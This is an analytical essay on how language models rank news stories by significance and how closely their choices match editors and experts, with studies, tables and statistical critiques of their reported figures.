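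If the model compares two stories at a time, it only has to choose which matters more, not decide what a score of 6 means. But *n* stories make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 30,000 articles make about 450 million. A sorting method that reuses earlier answers needs roughly 400,000 comparisons, but it assumes that the answers are consistent. A model might rank a coup above an earthquake, the earthquake above a trade deal and the trade deal above the coup, in which case no ranking fits all three answers. Models can also favor whichever story comes first, so a careful developer asks about each pair twice, with the order swapped, which doubles the cost.

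Showing the model a whole list is cheaper than asking about each item alone and closer to how editors work. One Hacker News user reported that it also produced better ratings. The drawback is that a story's rating depends on the other stories in the list. A moderate earthquake may rate higher in a batch of celebrity gossip than beside news of a war. In a long list, items near the top or bottom are also more likely to benefit from their position.

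Actually Relevant combines the approaches. The model first rates articles in batches in a cheap pass, then analyzes the promising ones in detail, and finally compares the most relevant stories with each other and discards half of them. This saves money, but most rejections happen in the first pass, which is the least careful, and the model never fully analyzes an article that was underrated there.

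### What a model can read off the page

Some news values are visible in the wording of a story, while others depend on facts outside it. Andersen (2025), in *The Learnability Hierarchy of News Values*, studied this difference in Danish news. Claude produced about 59,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how strongly sentences expressed ten news values. Andersen used these ratings to train versions of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, to recognize each value.

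Unexpectedness was the easiest for the programs to learn, followed by impact. A single word such as *omvendt* ("conversely") or *overraskende* ("surprising") often decided the result, but one program treated a sentence about a writer who "was not surprised" by a verdict as an expression of surprise. Timeliness and personalization were harder. Proximity to the audience was also difficult, and eliteness, meaning the high status of the people or institutions involved, was the hardest. Judging status requires knowing who somebody is, and judging proximity requires knowing where the readers live.

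The ranking partly reflects a shortage of examples, because Andersen had only 12 for members of the media elite and three for countries close to Denmark. The labels are also imperfect, since Claude's ratings of 700 sentences had a correlation of 0.69 with a human's. Today's large models hold far more information about people and places than BERT does, so eliteness should be easier for them to identify.

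The result for impact is the easiest to misread, because the program learned to recognize sentences about consequences, not to predict whether those consequences would occur. A press release that promises a "historic" change may contain the wording the program learned to recognize. The text often gives an event's scale, such as the number of people killed or evacuated. But novelty depends on what happened before, including events after the model's training ended, and potential depends on what usually happens next.

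In News Minimalist's first months, tabloid articles suggesting that the world was ending got very high scores, and rewording the instructions didn't help. To fix this, Vadim had the model rate each outlet's credibility as well. That created a new error, which a reader spotted in May 2023. A serious article on regenerative medicine had scored 2.8 for its content but fell to 0.3 because Vadim had told the model to give unfamiliar outlets a credibility of 1 out of 10.

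### Does heavy coverage raise the score?

One Hacker News user told Vadim that he didn't need AI, because the number of sites that publish a story already measures its significance. Vadim disagreed. When Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were talking about fighting each other, the story led most feeds that ranked by coverage or votes, while News Minimalist left it out of its top 50. But a model trained on journalists' past coverage might still give higher scores to heavily covered stories.

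Vasilyev and Bohannon's paper doesn't test this, although it sounds as if it does. They took up to 20,000 articles from each of four collections and sorted them into clusters by topic. For each cluster, they measured its distance from every other cluster, based on text similarity, and subtracted the median distance from the 90th percentile. They reasoned that important news comes up in coverage of many topics, which brings other clusters closer and lowers the median. With their main method of representing text, this difference had an average correlation of 0.35 with GPT-3.5's scores. Ignoring ties, the two measures put about two-thirds of cluster pairs in the same order.

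The model tended to give higher scores to topics with links to many other topics. But the number of outlets covering a story couldn't have affected the result, because three of the four collections came from one outlet each (the BBC, CNN and the *Daily Mail*) and the fourth came from Wikinews.

Vadim's emails allow a small direct check of whether scores track coverage, because they show each story's score beside the number of other sources that covered it. In one email from late March 2026, a story about two giant planets forming around a young star scored 6.2 with 13 other sources, while one about genetic testing for women's Olympic events scored 5.6 with 81. Across all 18 stories in that email and one from early March, the rank correlation between score and coverage is close to zero (about −0.05). But these stories had all already passed 5.5, and coverage could still help to separate them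 from the tens of thousands that didn't.

Coverage can also matter without influencing any single score. Vadim notes that when many outlets cover a topic, their descriptions vary more, and one of them is more likely to reach the top. If each article about an event has a 5 percent chance of scoring above the cutoff, the event has a 40 percent chance of getting in with ten articles and a 92 percent chance with fifty. Real articles often repeat the same agency report, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it always favors events that journalists have already chosen.

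News Minimalist has at times given coverage a more direct role in the ranking. In an issue from about December 2024, the main stories had to score above 5.9, but "highly covered" ones needed only 5.5. In the same issue, Vadim announced that only paying subscribers would get stories with a single source. A local reporter's exclusive might therefore score well and still not reach free readers.

### The cutoff and the summary

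Few articles make the final selection. The email from late March 2026 contained ten stories out of the 96,074 that Gemini had read in three days. With so few selected, the position of the cutoff matters at least as much as the order of the stories above it, and a scoring error of a tenth of a point can keep an event out of the email.

Actually Relevant fills its weekly newsletter by quota, with two stories from each of four areas. civictech.guide's *Actually Relevant* lists these as human development, planet and climate, existential threats, and science and technology. The quota keeps one big subject from crowding out the rest, but it can also exclude the week's third-best climate story in favor of a weaker technology story. A change of government has no obvious category. A second quota reserves room for uplifting stories.

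How a site orders its stories is a separate decision from how it scores them. In January 2025, a reader complained that News Minimalist's top article was about Gazan families hoping to return home, when the real news was the previous day's ceasefire. Vadim replied that the site showed the newest stories first by default. Readers who sorted by significance instead would find the ceasefire second out of about 40,000 articles.

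In the last step, the model decides which facts about an event to keep. News Minimalist summarizes one article at a time so that a reader can trace every statement to a single source, but the summary also lacks any facts that source left out. In Meenan's pipeline, which uses several articles, a small model first collects important claims with word-for-word quotations, and ordinary code confirms that each quotation appears in the source. A larger model then writes a headline and two bullet points from these claims, and a final pass checks them against the quotations. These checks should catch most invented claims, but they won't detect that a death toll or a denial is missing if the small model failed to collect it.

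## How closely do models match professional editors?

A pipeline can work as its developer intended and still put the wrong story first. One way to check its judgment is to give journalists and models the same items and compare their choices. European public broadcasters and a team at Northwestern University each published such a comparison in 2025. A third group inferred editors' preferences from the layout of news homepages.

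The best models came fairly close to the average judgment of a panel of journalists. But the journalists on these panels often disagreed with each other, so a model couldn't match all of them.

### Thirty articles and 27 editors

Some members of the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, share articles through an exchange called A European Perspective. The exchange takes in about 2,000 new stories a day, far more than an editor can read. The Public Service Algorithm is a set of prompts for rating each story with a language model, based on the broadcasters' values. According to *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*, the project's one-page description on yepnews.eu, the algorithm helps editors find stories that serve the public, rather than promoting whatever is likely to get clicks.

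Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, compared models with editors on 30 articles that they drew at random from the exchange and had translated into English. They invited 30 experienced editors, and 27 took part. The editors scored the articles from 0 to 5 on four criteria:

- In-depth analysis: the story explains an important issue with expertise and facts.
- Diversity: it covers under-reported communities and adds new voices.
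- Cross-border relevance: it would interest a wider European audience.
- Forward-looking: it presents constructive approaches to common problems.

The study tests whether models apply a broadcaster's stated values, such as depth, diversity and constructive ideas, as its editors do. These values don't measure significance, so the study doesn't test whether models would choose the same lead story. A three-sentence report of a coup, for example, could score zero for all three and still be the most important story of the day.

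Eight models, all from 2024, rated the same articles. Each criterion had its own prompt, and the model had to give its reasons before its score. The prompts were longer than the editors' guide and included examples, because the editors could rely on their experience.

### Why a reliable panel can contain editors who disagree

Mel and Noir measured the editors' agreement with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). They used ICC(2,k), which estimates how far the panel's average scores reflect real differences between the articles rather than differences between the editors. A value of 1 means another panel of the same size would arrive at the same averages, and 0 means the averages are noise. The ICCs for the four criteria ranged from 0.747 to 0.942, which is moderate to excellent by the usual conventions.

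These figures describe the average of many people, and averaging cancels out personal quirks. A standard formula relates the two:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one editor's scores, k is the number of editors and R is the reliability of their average. Mel and Noir had to leave out editors who had rated too few articles. Suppose that 20 remained. The formula then gives these values for a single editor:

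| Criterion | Panel average (ICC) | One editor, if 20 took part |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.942 | 0.45 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.891 | 0.29 |
| Diversity | 0.791 | 0.16 |
| Forward-looking | 0.747 | 0.13 |

A panel can therefore be quite reliable on diversity even though any two of its members would often score the same article differently. In the raw ratings, the highest and lowest scores for an article were typically about two points apart. One editor's diversity scores averaged 0.18, and another's averaged 3.2. The editors agreed most on articles that plainly failed a criterion.

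Some of this disagreement is only a difference in strictness. This version of the ICC counts a strict editor and a lenient one as disagreeing even if they rank the articles in the same order.

The editors also completed only 68.9 percent of the ratings. Mel and Noir report more than 4,000 ratings, but 30 people scoring 30 articles on four criteria can produce at most 3,600, and the paper's other figures imply a little over 2,000.

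### The top five

Mel and Noir then averaged the editors' scores, took the five highest-scoring articles and compared them with each model's top five. They used two measures. Precision@5 is the share of the model's five articles that are also in the editors' five, in any order. NDCG@5 takes order into account. It starts from this sum:

DCG@5 = rel₁ / log₂(2) + rel₂ / log₂(3) + … + rel₅ / log₂(6)

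Each rel is the editors' average score for the article the model put in that position. The first article's score counts in full, the second's counts at 63 percent, and the fifth's at 39 percent. Dividing the weighted sum by the highest possible total gives a number between 0 and 1. An article the editors placed sixth gets no credit under Precision@5 but nearly full credit under NDCG@5.

| Model | Articles shared with the editors' top five | Precision@5 | NDCG@5 |
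|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Command R+ | 2 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| WizardLM 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The paper reports 0.75 for the two best models, which can't be right because a share of five articles must be a multiple of 0.2. The article lists show that each model chose four of the same articles as the editors, so the table above gives 0.80.

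Two lists of five drawn at random from 30 articles share two or more by chance about 18 percent of the time, three or more about 2 percent, and four or more about once in 1,100 draws. Qwen and Mistral Nemo clearly did better than chance. The three models that shared two articles with the editors are hard to distinguish from chance, since one or two of eight random lists would usually match at least that many. Of these three, the evidence is strongest for Command R+, which ranked the editors' first and second choices first and second. Mistral Large ranked its two matches fourth and fifth, which accounts for much of the gap between the two models' NDCG scores.

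Most of the models also differed from the editors in the same ways. Six of the eight models put Article 28 in their top five, though the editors didn't, and only WizardLM 2 picked Article 01, the editors' fifth choice.

Models came closest to the editors on depth and cross-border relevance. They tended to score diversity lower than the editors did. Mel and Noir suspect that models miss signs of diversity that the text doesn't spell out, such as whether a community usually gets covered. Andersen's programs had similar trouble with news values that depend on facts outside the text.

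Mel and Noir concluded that a model can approximate the collective judgment of a team of editors. The two best results support that conclusion for these 30 articles. But one different article changes a model's precision by 0.2, and Mistral's small model beat its large one, which suggests that the models' order in the table is partly accidental. It would also help to know how many of the panel's top five a typical editor would have picked. GPT-4o did as well as a professional if the answer is three, but even Qwen fell short if it is five.

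### A reporter's beat

In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, the Northwestern team (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) studied an earlier stage of the work, when a reporter looks for leads. They chose a beat they knew well, the use of generative AI in newsrooms, and prompted a model to list each use of AI described in an article and rate its newsworthiness from 1 to 5. The prompt included four criteria: relevance to current issues, the number of people affected, potential for controversy and, with double weight, whether a general audience could understand the story.

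Three of the researchers extracted 75 uses from 20 articles and rated them too. To measure their agreement, the team calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people give the same score to 40 percent of the items and would have matched on 35 percent by chance, kappa is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 0.08. Kappa for the Northwestern pairs ranged from 0.034 to 0.290, which is low for colleagues who had worked on the same prompt. The basic form of kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, so the raters may have been closer than these values suggest.

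Five OpenAI models did the same job:

| Model | Uses found, of 75 | False finds | Correlation with the raters' average | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72 | 7 | 0.52 | 44% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 24 | 0.48 | 37% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 65 | 2 | 0.46 | 46% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 11 | 0.27 | 16% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 7 | 0.23 | 14% | 76% |

o3 missed only three of the items the researchers had listed. GPT-5 was the newest of the five models, but it missed 15 and added 24 that weren't on the list.

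The last column makes the models look more accurate than they are. Hagar and colleagues also report R², which compares a model's errors with those of a program that gives every item the average human score. R² was negative for all five models, meaning that their errors were larger than the program's by this measure. The published errors imply that the raters' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.67. If those averages followed roughly a bell curve, about 86 percent of them were within one point of the mean, so the program would have been within one point about as often as o3.

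Unlike such a program, though, the models could sort stories at least roughly. Much of their error came from consistently scoring too high, which a developer could fix by subtracting a constant. The correlation is therefore a fairer measure of how well they rank stories.

The raters' disagreement also limits the correlation. If each rater's score mixes a view that all three share with personal taste, a model that captured the shared view perfectly would still not match their average, which retains some of that taste. Its expected correlation with the average would be √R, with R from the formula above. If the scores of any two raters correlated at 0.3, the limit for an average of three would be 0.75. If they correlated at 0.1, the limit would be 0.5, and o3 would already have reached it. Kappa can't be converted into a correlation, so o3's result could be close to the best possible or well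 below it.

### A week with a reporter

The team then ran o3 on live news for a week. The software collected 89 articles through Google Alerts, and the model extracted 274 uses of AI. A reporter on the beat, who was also one of the researchers, checked a random sample of 20, four of which were duplicates.

The reporter and the model gave the same score to only four of the 15 items (26.7 percent) and came within one point on seven (46.7 percent). Their average ratings were close, at 3.47 for the reporter and 3.27 for the model, but that is weak evidence of similar judgment because two sets of scores can have nearly the same average and still disagree about most of the stories.

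When the model's score was too high, the cause was usually a vague description, such as "AI-driven investigative tools". Such an item might have become a story with more reporting, but the reporter wanted concrete details before spending time on it. The model scored items too low when it gave too little weight to practical effects in a newsroom compared with technical novelty.

Part of this may come from the prompt. It gave double weight to whether a general audience would understand the story and omitted how specific the information was, which mattered most to the reporter. A better prompt might fix that, but someone first has to notice what the reporter wants, and reporters may not know until they see a bad lead.

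The reporter gave a high rating to half of the leads that o3 rated 4 or higher, and o3 identified half of the leads the reporter valued. Three of the leads they agreed on were new to the reporter. A daily run took about 12 minutes and cost about 15 cents, so three good leads are a fair return for a tool that suggests stories to a person. If o3 alone had chosen which items to forward, it would have dropped half of the good ones.

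Both panel studies used models that are at least a year old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with the models of late 2026. Newer models would probably read the articles more carefully and might recognize vague claims more often, but the raters they are compared with would still disagree with each other.

### Preferences from the layout of a page

Panels are small and their members rate stories without a deadline, whereas homepages show what editors did on an ordinary working day. *Spatial Layouts in News Homepages Capture Human Preferences* (Spangher, Vu and colleagues, 2025) used 363,340 snapshots of more than 3,000 news homepages that volunteers captured twice a day between 2019 and 2024.

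The researchers assumed that editors give more space and a higher position to the stories they prefer. For 31 American outlets, they trained a small language model to predict, from the text of two neighboring stories, which one the outlet had favored. The models learned from examples on each outlet's own pages, while the chatbots in the panel studies worked from written instructions.

Layout is an imperfect record of news judgment. Some parts of a homepage list the latest stories, and Shoemaker and Cohen had found that journalists' rankings often differed from the prominence their newspapers gave the same stories. Spangher and colleagues therefore asked three professional journalists to judge 100 pairs of *New York Times* stories. Their agreement was moderate (kappas of 0.55 to 0.6) but much higher than at Northwestern, perhaps because choosing between two stories is easier than deciding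 which stories deserve a rating of 4.

The F1 scores below are for the best of the five models the team tried. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that were right) with recall (the share of actual positives it found) on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the model learned to predict | F1 against the layout | F1 against the journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Which story takes up more space | 93 | 31 |
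| Which story is in a better position | 70 | 61 |
| A combination of the two | 75 | 70 |

The model that learned about space on the page was nearly always right about the page but matched the journalists' judgments poorly. Random guessing would score about 50 if each story in a pair was equally likely to be the better one. A story may take up space because it has a long headline or a large photograph, and a model can learn these design habits without learning what editors consider important. A high score in the first column is therefore not enough to show news judgment.

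### Fox News and *Mother Jones*

The homepage study reports that Fox News, on the American right, and *Mother Jones*, a left-wing magazine, have some of the most similar preferences of the nine outlets compared. The team had the model for each outlet rank the same sets of 1,000 articles and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The two outlets cover different topics, so the team took the result as a sign that editors across the political divide share a sense of what deserves prominence.

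That is plausible, since many news values have nothing to do with party, but the Fox News model is too weak to support it. Its F1 was 39, against 63 for the *Mother Jones* model and 81 for the best model in the table, which was trained on a site about the climate. It chose correctly 67 percent of the time, but the correct answer was usually "no". The printed precision and recall imply that a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 82 percent of the time. Those two columns may have been swapped by mistake, in which case the figure is 65 percent. Either way, the model had learned little about how Fox News arranges its page. Two weak models could agree with each other because both tend to pick longer headlines, for example.

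The claim also changed between versions. An earlier version of *NewsHomepages* (Welsh, Kaz and colleagues, 2025) named Breitbart, another right-wing outlet, as the one that resembled *Mother Jones*. The Breitbart model's F1 was 23. The scores for individual outlets are the same in both versions, so better models don't explain the change. In the earlier version the researchers wrote that they "hesitate to draw firm conclusions", and in both they acknowledged the central gap, which is that nobody has asked an editor at one outlet to rank another outlet's stories.

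*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives further reason for caution. In October 2026, the team returned to the homepages with a larger model and stricter checks. The model now had to predict whether a story was in the upper or lower half of the top part of a homepage. At first, it scored a random upper-half story above a random lower-half one 98.9 percent of the time.

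Most of that success came from clues that had little to do with judging one story against another. Some outlets had far more stories in the upper half than others, so recognizing the outlet helped. The prompt also listed the other headlines in page order, which revealed the missing story's place. The same day's headlines also appeared in both the training and test data. After the team removed these clues and balanced the topics, the figure was about 63 percent. For two stories from the same homepage, it was about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

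Balancing the topics also removed some easy but real editorial judgments, such as putting a disaster above a recipe. A service that got only these right would still be useful. On the harder choices that remained, such as which of two political stories should go first, a model trained on thousands of front pages was right 65 percent of the time, only modestly better than chance.

People who looked at the editors' story placements could explain between 69 and 90 percent of them with familiar news values such as timeliness, impact and conflict. The researchers took this to mean that editors' reasons can be put into words, even though their own model did little better with written criteria than with simple mechanical checks of the text. But explaining a decision is easier than predicting it. Someone who knows that an editor placed a trade deal above a flood can cite the deal's impact, and could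 have cited the flood's drama if the order had been reversed.

### When several editors want the same story

The same researchers also studied press releases, where the effect of editors' disagreement is easier to see. They tracked which ones led to stories at 17 outlets. Of the 32,789 releases that at least one outlet covered, 88 percent appeared at only one. When success meant coverage by at least one outlet, a model scored a random successful release above a random unsuccessful one 58 percent of the time. The figure was about 68 percent for releases covered by at least two outlets and about 71 percent for those covered by at least three.

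Part of the improvement comes from cleaner data, because some of the single appearances were automatic copies of agency text that no editor had chosen. Agreement between newsrooms probably explains another part. If three newsrooms independently choose a release, it has some quality that appeals to editors in general, and a model can learn to recognize that quality. A release that only one newsroom chose may have been picked because of one reporter's interests or a space to fill that afternoon, as with many of Mr. Gates's decisions.

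A clearer question can also raise agreement between raters. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts used carefully refined written standards to judge news reports by AI systems. Their agreement on whether a report was neutral was 0.72 by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, and an AI judge matched their verdicts with an F1 of 0.85. Their agreement on political lean was 0.65. Clearer standards may not improve agreement on newsworthiness as much, because a reader can judge neutrality mostly from the report itself, while whether a story belongs on the front page depends on the audience and on what else happened that day. A newsroom could define newsworthiness more strictly, but its raters would then agree partly because the definition had settled questions that editors normally argue about.

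Disagreement among people does not explain every poor match between a model and an editor. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested about 1,200 concepts that people use to judge texts. One model labeled examples according to a concept, and another tried to work out the concept from the labels. People agreed moderately or well on 76 percent of the concepts that the models struggled to convey. So when a model and an editor differ, the model may have missed something other editors would recognize.

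### What a match would mean

A fair test would compare the model with the editors it might replace. Researchers could take one editor off the panel and count how many of the others' top five stories that editor picked. Repeating this for every editor would give a range of scores to compare with the model's. A model near the middle of that range would agree with the panel about as much as a typical editor does. Neither panel study reports this comparison, so we don't know whether any of the models had reached that level.

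Even a model that passed could make a different kind of mistake from a person. An editor's strange choice at one newspaper rarely recurs at another, but Article 28 appeared on six models' lists. If many services relied on models that share such a preference, readers would keep seeing the same odd choice, and a story that the models undervalued could be missing from all of those services.

The evidence is fairly good that models can discard stories hardly any editor would want. The European editors agreed best on the articles that failed a criterion, and the best models' lists overlapped heavily with theirs. When models choose among the remaining stories, matching "editors" means matching an average, and no actual newspaper has an average editor. An editor in Juneau who leads with the flood buyout and one in Anchorage who leads with the state budget can both be right about their readers.

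Aiming for the average also has a drawback, because a model that learned to pick only what most editors agree on would leave out exclusives. Nearly nine in ten of the press releases that got covered appeared in only one of the 17 outlets. Many of those stories were surely trivial, but an exclusive begins the same way, with one editor wanting a story that the others passed over.

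## Do models share experts' priorities, and can they report their own?

Editors who want to know which facts a model will keep can ask it what it considers important, or have it shorten texts and see what it leaves out. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, did both with 13 models and compared the results with the ratings of 18 subject experts. The models' answers poorly predicted what their summaries contained, and on average neither the answers nor the summaries matched the experts' ratings well.

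A model's stated priorities are the ratings it gives when asked directly, and its observed priorities are what it selects or keeps when it has to choose. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) traces this distinction to economics and marketing, which use it because people also describe their preferences in ways that don't match what they do. For example, someone may say in a survey that foreign news matters most but then choose to read the football results.

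### What survives in ten words

Trienes and colleagues had each model summarize the same text in up to 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. They assumed that a model drops the least important information first as the word limit shrinks. They drew up questions that a given kind of text usually answers, such as which treatment a clinical trial tested, and measured how much of each answer remained in each summary.

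One of the texts describes a trial of a diabetes drug called DBPR108, and one of the questions is how the researchers selected the patients and divided them into groups. A model writes a full answer from the original text and then splits it into single claims. For this trial, the claims might be:

- Several medical centers took part.
- Chance decided which treatment each patient got.
- Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting what.
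- The patients were adults with type 2 diabetes.
- They got DBPR108, an existing drug called sitagliptin, or a placebo.
- There were 766 patients.
- DBPR108 went to 462 of them.
- Sitagliptin and the placebo went to 152 each.

In an invented example, a 20-word summary reads, "In a randomized trial of 766 adults with type 2 diabetes, researchers compared the drug DBPR108 with sitagliptin and placebo." A checking program should find that it contains four of the eight claims, so the question scores 0.5. If the 10-word version is "New drug DBPR108 tested against sitagliptin and placebo in diabetes", it contains only the claim about the three treatments, and the score falls to 0.125.

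The researchers averaged these scores over all the texts that answered the question. For the clinical trials, even ten-word summaries included the topic of the study and the condition it treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26 percent of the abstracts answered the question about side effects, but when they did, the summaries mentioned side effects fairly consistently, so the models weren't simply keeping whatever trial reports usually contain.

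The researchers used 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. They picked unusual summarizing tasks so that the models would have seen few ready-made examples in training.

### Do different models keep the same things?

When the researchers repeated the summaries five times, a model's observed priorities had an average correlation of 0.98 between runs. Even a program that picked sentences at random scored 0.92 on this test, because averaging over 90 or more documents smooths out most of the variation. A stricter test checked whether the same individual claims appeared each time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the result was about 0.80 for the clinical trials and 0.75 for the other texts. A model's overall priorities are therefore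 very stable, although the details it keeps from any one text vary somewhat.

The models' priorities were also similar. Models from the same developer didn't consistently agree with each other more than models from different developers did, and the newer and larger ones tended to agree more with GPT-4o-mini. A reader who tries a second chatbot to see what the first left out may get much the same selection.

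Newer models seem to have common preferences in other areas too. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 models from ten providers chose between tasks and then had to carry out the ones they chose. All 20 showed similar preferences, but the experiment tested choices between tasks rather than facts. Models that broadly agree on what belongs in a summary may also still disagree about what comes first, which is the most important choice for a front page. In *Supernova Event Dataset* (2025), three small models ranked the critical events in the life of the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar. Phi-4 put his Nobel Prize first, while Orca 2 and Qwen 2.5 put his discovery of the Chandrasekhar limit first. This example covers only one person's life and three weak models.

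### What the physicians wanted

The experts were three physicians for the clinical trials and five graduate students or academics for each of the other kinds of text. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for a summary to answer each question. The models rated the same questions under nearly the same instructions.

All three physicians gave a 5 to the question about significant statistical results, and the models gave it 4.0. But when the researchers converted the priorities observed in the models' summaries to the same scale, statistical results got only 2.5. The authors' recommendations got 4.6 in the summaries but 2.0 from the physicians, one of whom called drawing conclusions "a job for the reader". A doctor who relied on the summaries would learn what the authors recommended but much less about the evidence for it.

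The scoring probably exaggerates this gap. An answer about statistics can contain a dozen numbers, and a summary that gives only the main outcome's number loses most of the points. The summaries scored 4.6 on the main outcome, so they usually reported whether a treatment worked, even if they left out how certain the result was.

The table shows correlations between the different sets of priorities. "All models" is the average across the models tested.

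| Texts | Experts with each other | All models' ratings with experts | GPT-4o's ratings with experts | All models' summaries with experts | Random sentences with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Related work | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

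Averaged over the four kinds of text, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.32 for the models' ratings, 0.24 for their summaries and 0.22 for random sentences. By this measure, the summaries reflected the experts' priorities hardly better than random sentences did. On meetings, however, the summaries of four models, including GPT-4o-mini, reached between 0.51 and 0.59, close to the experts' agreement with each other.

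Trienes and colleagues conclude that models match human priorities only weakly or moderately. That is right for the average model, but GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts' more closely than the experts matched each other on all four kinds of text in the table. The paper reports averages over pairs of raters, so the two columns should be roughly comparable. GPT-4o's summaries agreed much less with the experts, at about 0.25 on the three kinds of text it summarized. It could rate the questions much as a physician would and still write a summary that left out what the physician wanted. That gives developers a reason to put the priorities in the prompt, as Trienes and colleagues recommend.

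None of the texts was a news story, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The experts also rated questions without writing summaries, and their summaries might not have followed their own ratings either. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a way around this last problem in medicine, a program that learns from clinicians' past summaries how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of a patient's record. The program flags an omission when a model's summary lacks something that clinicians would very probably have included. This standard reflects what experts do, including their bad habits, so if clinicians routinely leave out a patient's housing problems, the program won't flag a summary that omits them.

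*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) suggests that summaries by people are still more informative and more faithful to the source than those by models when judges ignore how smoothly the text reads.

### Panels on findings and disasters

Diakopoulos (2023) made an early comparison of models' and specialists' judgments of newsworthiness in *Finding Newsworthy Documents using Generative AI*. He had GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT rate 55 abstracts from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, and compared their scores with those of two science and technology journalists. The models' scores correlated moderately with the journalists' average. The best prompt listed news values, while the others only described the task or told the model to act as a prize-winning journalist.

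The two journalists' ratings had a correlation of only 0.33, so their average was a shaky standard. Diakopoulos also spent more than ten hours adjusting the prompts on the same 55 abstracts he used to measure success, so the result would probably be worse on new ones. He himself called for separate test data.

Later studies are much larger. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had models propose hypotheses based on recent papers and asked the papers' authors to rate them for qualities such as novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. Three other models then rated the hypotheses, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. Like GPT-3.5's scores for news, the models' ratings bunched in the upper middle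 of the scale, and encouraging the models to use extreme scores helped little.

The scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, but this bias probably doesn't explain most of their disagreement with the models. A model can't share the bias if it doesn't know what the scientist had proposed, so the researchers also gave the models a persona based on each scientist's ideas. Agreement improved only slightly.

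Training on the experts' ratings helped more. A fairly small Qwen model trained this way correctly picked which of two hypotheses a biologist had found more novel 69 percent of the time. For comparison, in the conference reviews the team examined, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61 percent of the time.

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found a similar pattern using a measure closer to significance. They reduced each of 120 management papers to its research question and theoretical framing, then tested who could tell which of four journal tiers had published it.

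| Who judged | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| 11 leading models of March 2026, on average | 31.1% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Small model trained on earlier papers and their tiers | 59.2% |

The panel had 48 editors and board members, but only about three of them rated each paper, and raters agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa of 0.03 to 0.05). They also judged the papers without seeing any methods or results, which no editor would normally do. The small model's success shows that journals' past choices contain a pattern a program can learn, but that pattern may include fashions and prejudices as well as good judgment. If leading journals had overlooked an important subject for years, a model trained on their choices would overlook it too.

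Models' judgments come much closer to experts' when the material itself contains most of the answer. In Britain's Research Excellence Framework, expert panels periodically grade university research. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini score departments' statements about their own research environments. The correlation with the panels' scores was above 0.7 in 14 of 34 fields and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. For individual journal articles, the correlation for Google's small Gemma model was below 0.3 in most fields, according to *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025).

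The two results aren't strictly comparable because the models differ and the study of articles used each department's average score instead of a score for each article. Still, a department's statement includes numbers and a description of its strengths, while the importance of an article depends partly on what other researchers knew before and what they do with it afterward. Even with the higher correlations, Kousha and Thelwall thought it unlikely that anyone would consider the match close enough to delegate the grading fully. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that averaging 30 of ChatGPT's scores brings it closer to the experts than a single score does, but notes that research quality may have no true value on which nearly all experts would agree.

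Humanitarian aid offers a closer comparison for events. Relief organizations publish situation reports on casualties, damage and needs after a disaster. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 such reports with 261 that models wrote from social media posts about the same five disasters. Kumar identified 15 topics that professional reports usually cover and had other models judge how fully each report covered them. For Cyclone Idai in 2019, one judge gave the best set of model-written reports 0.827 out of 1 and the professional ones 0.821, a difference that chance could easily explain. The other three judges scored the professional reports higher.

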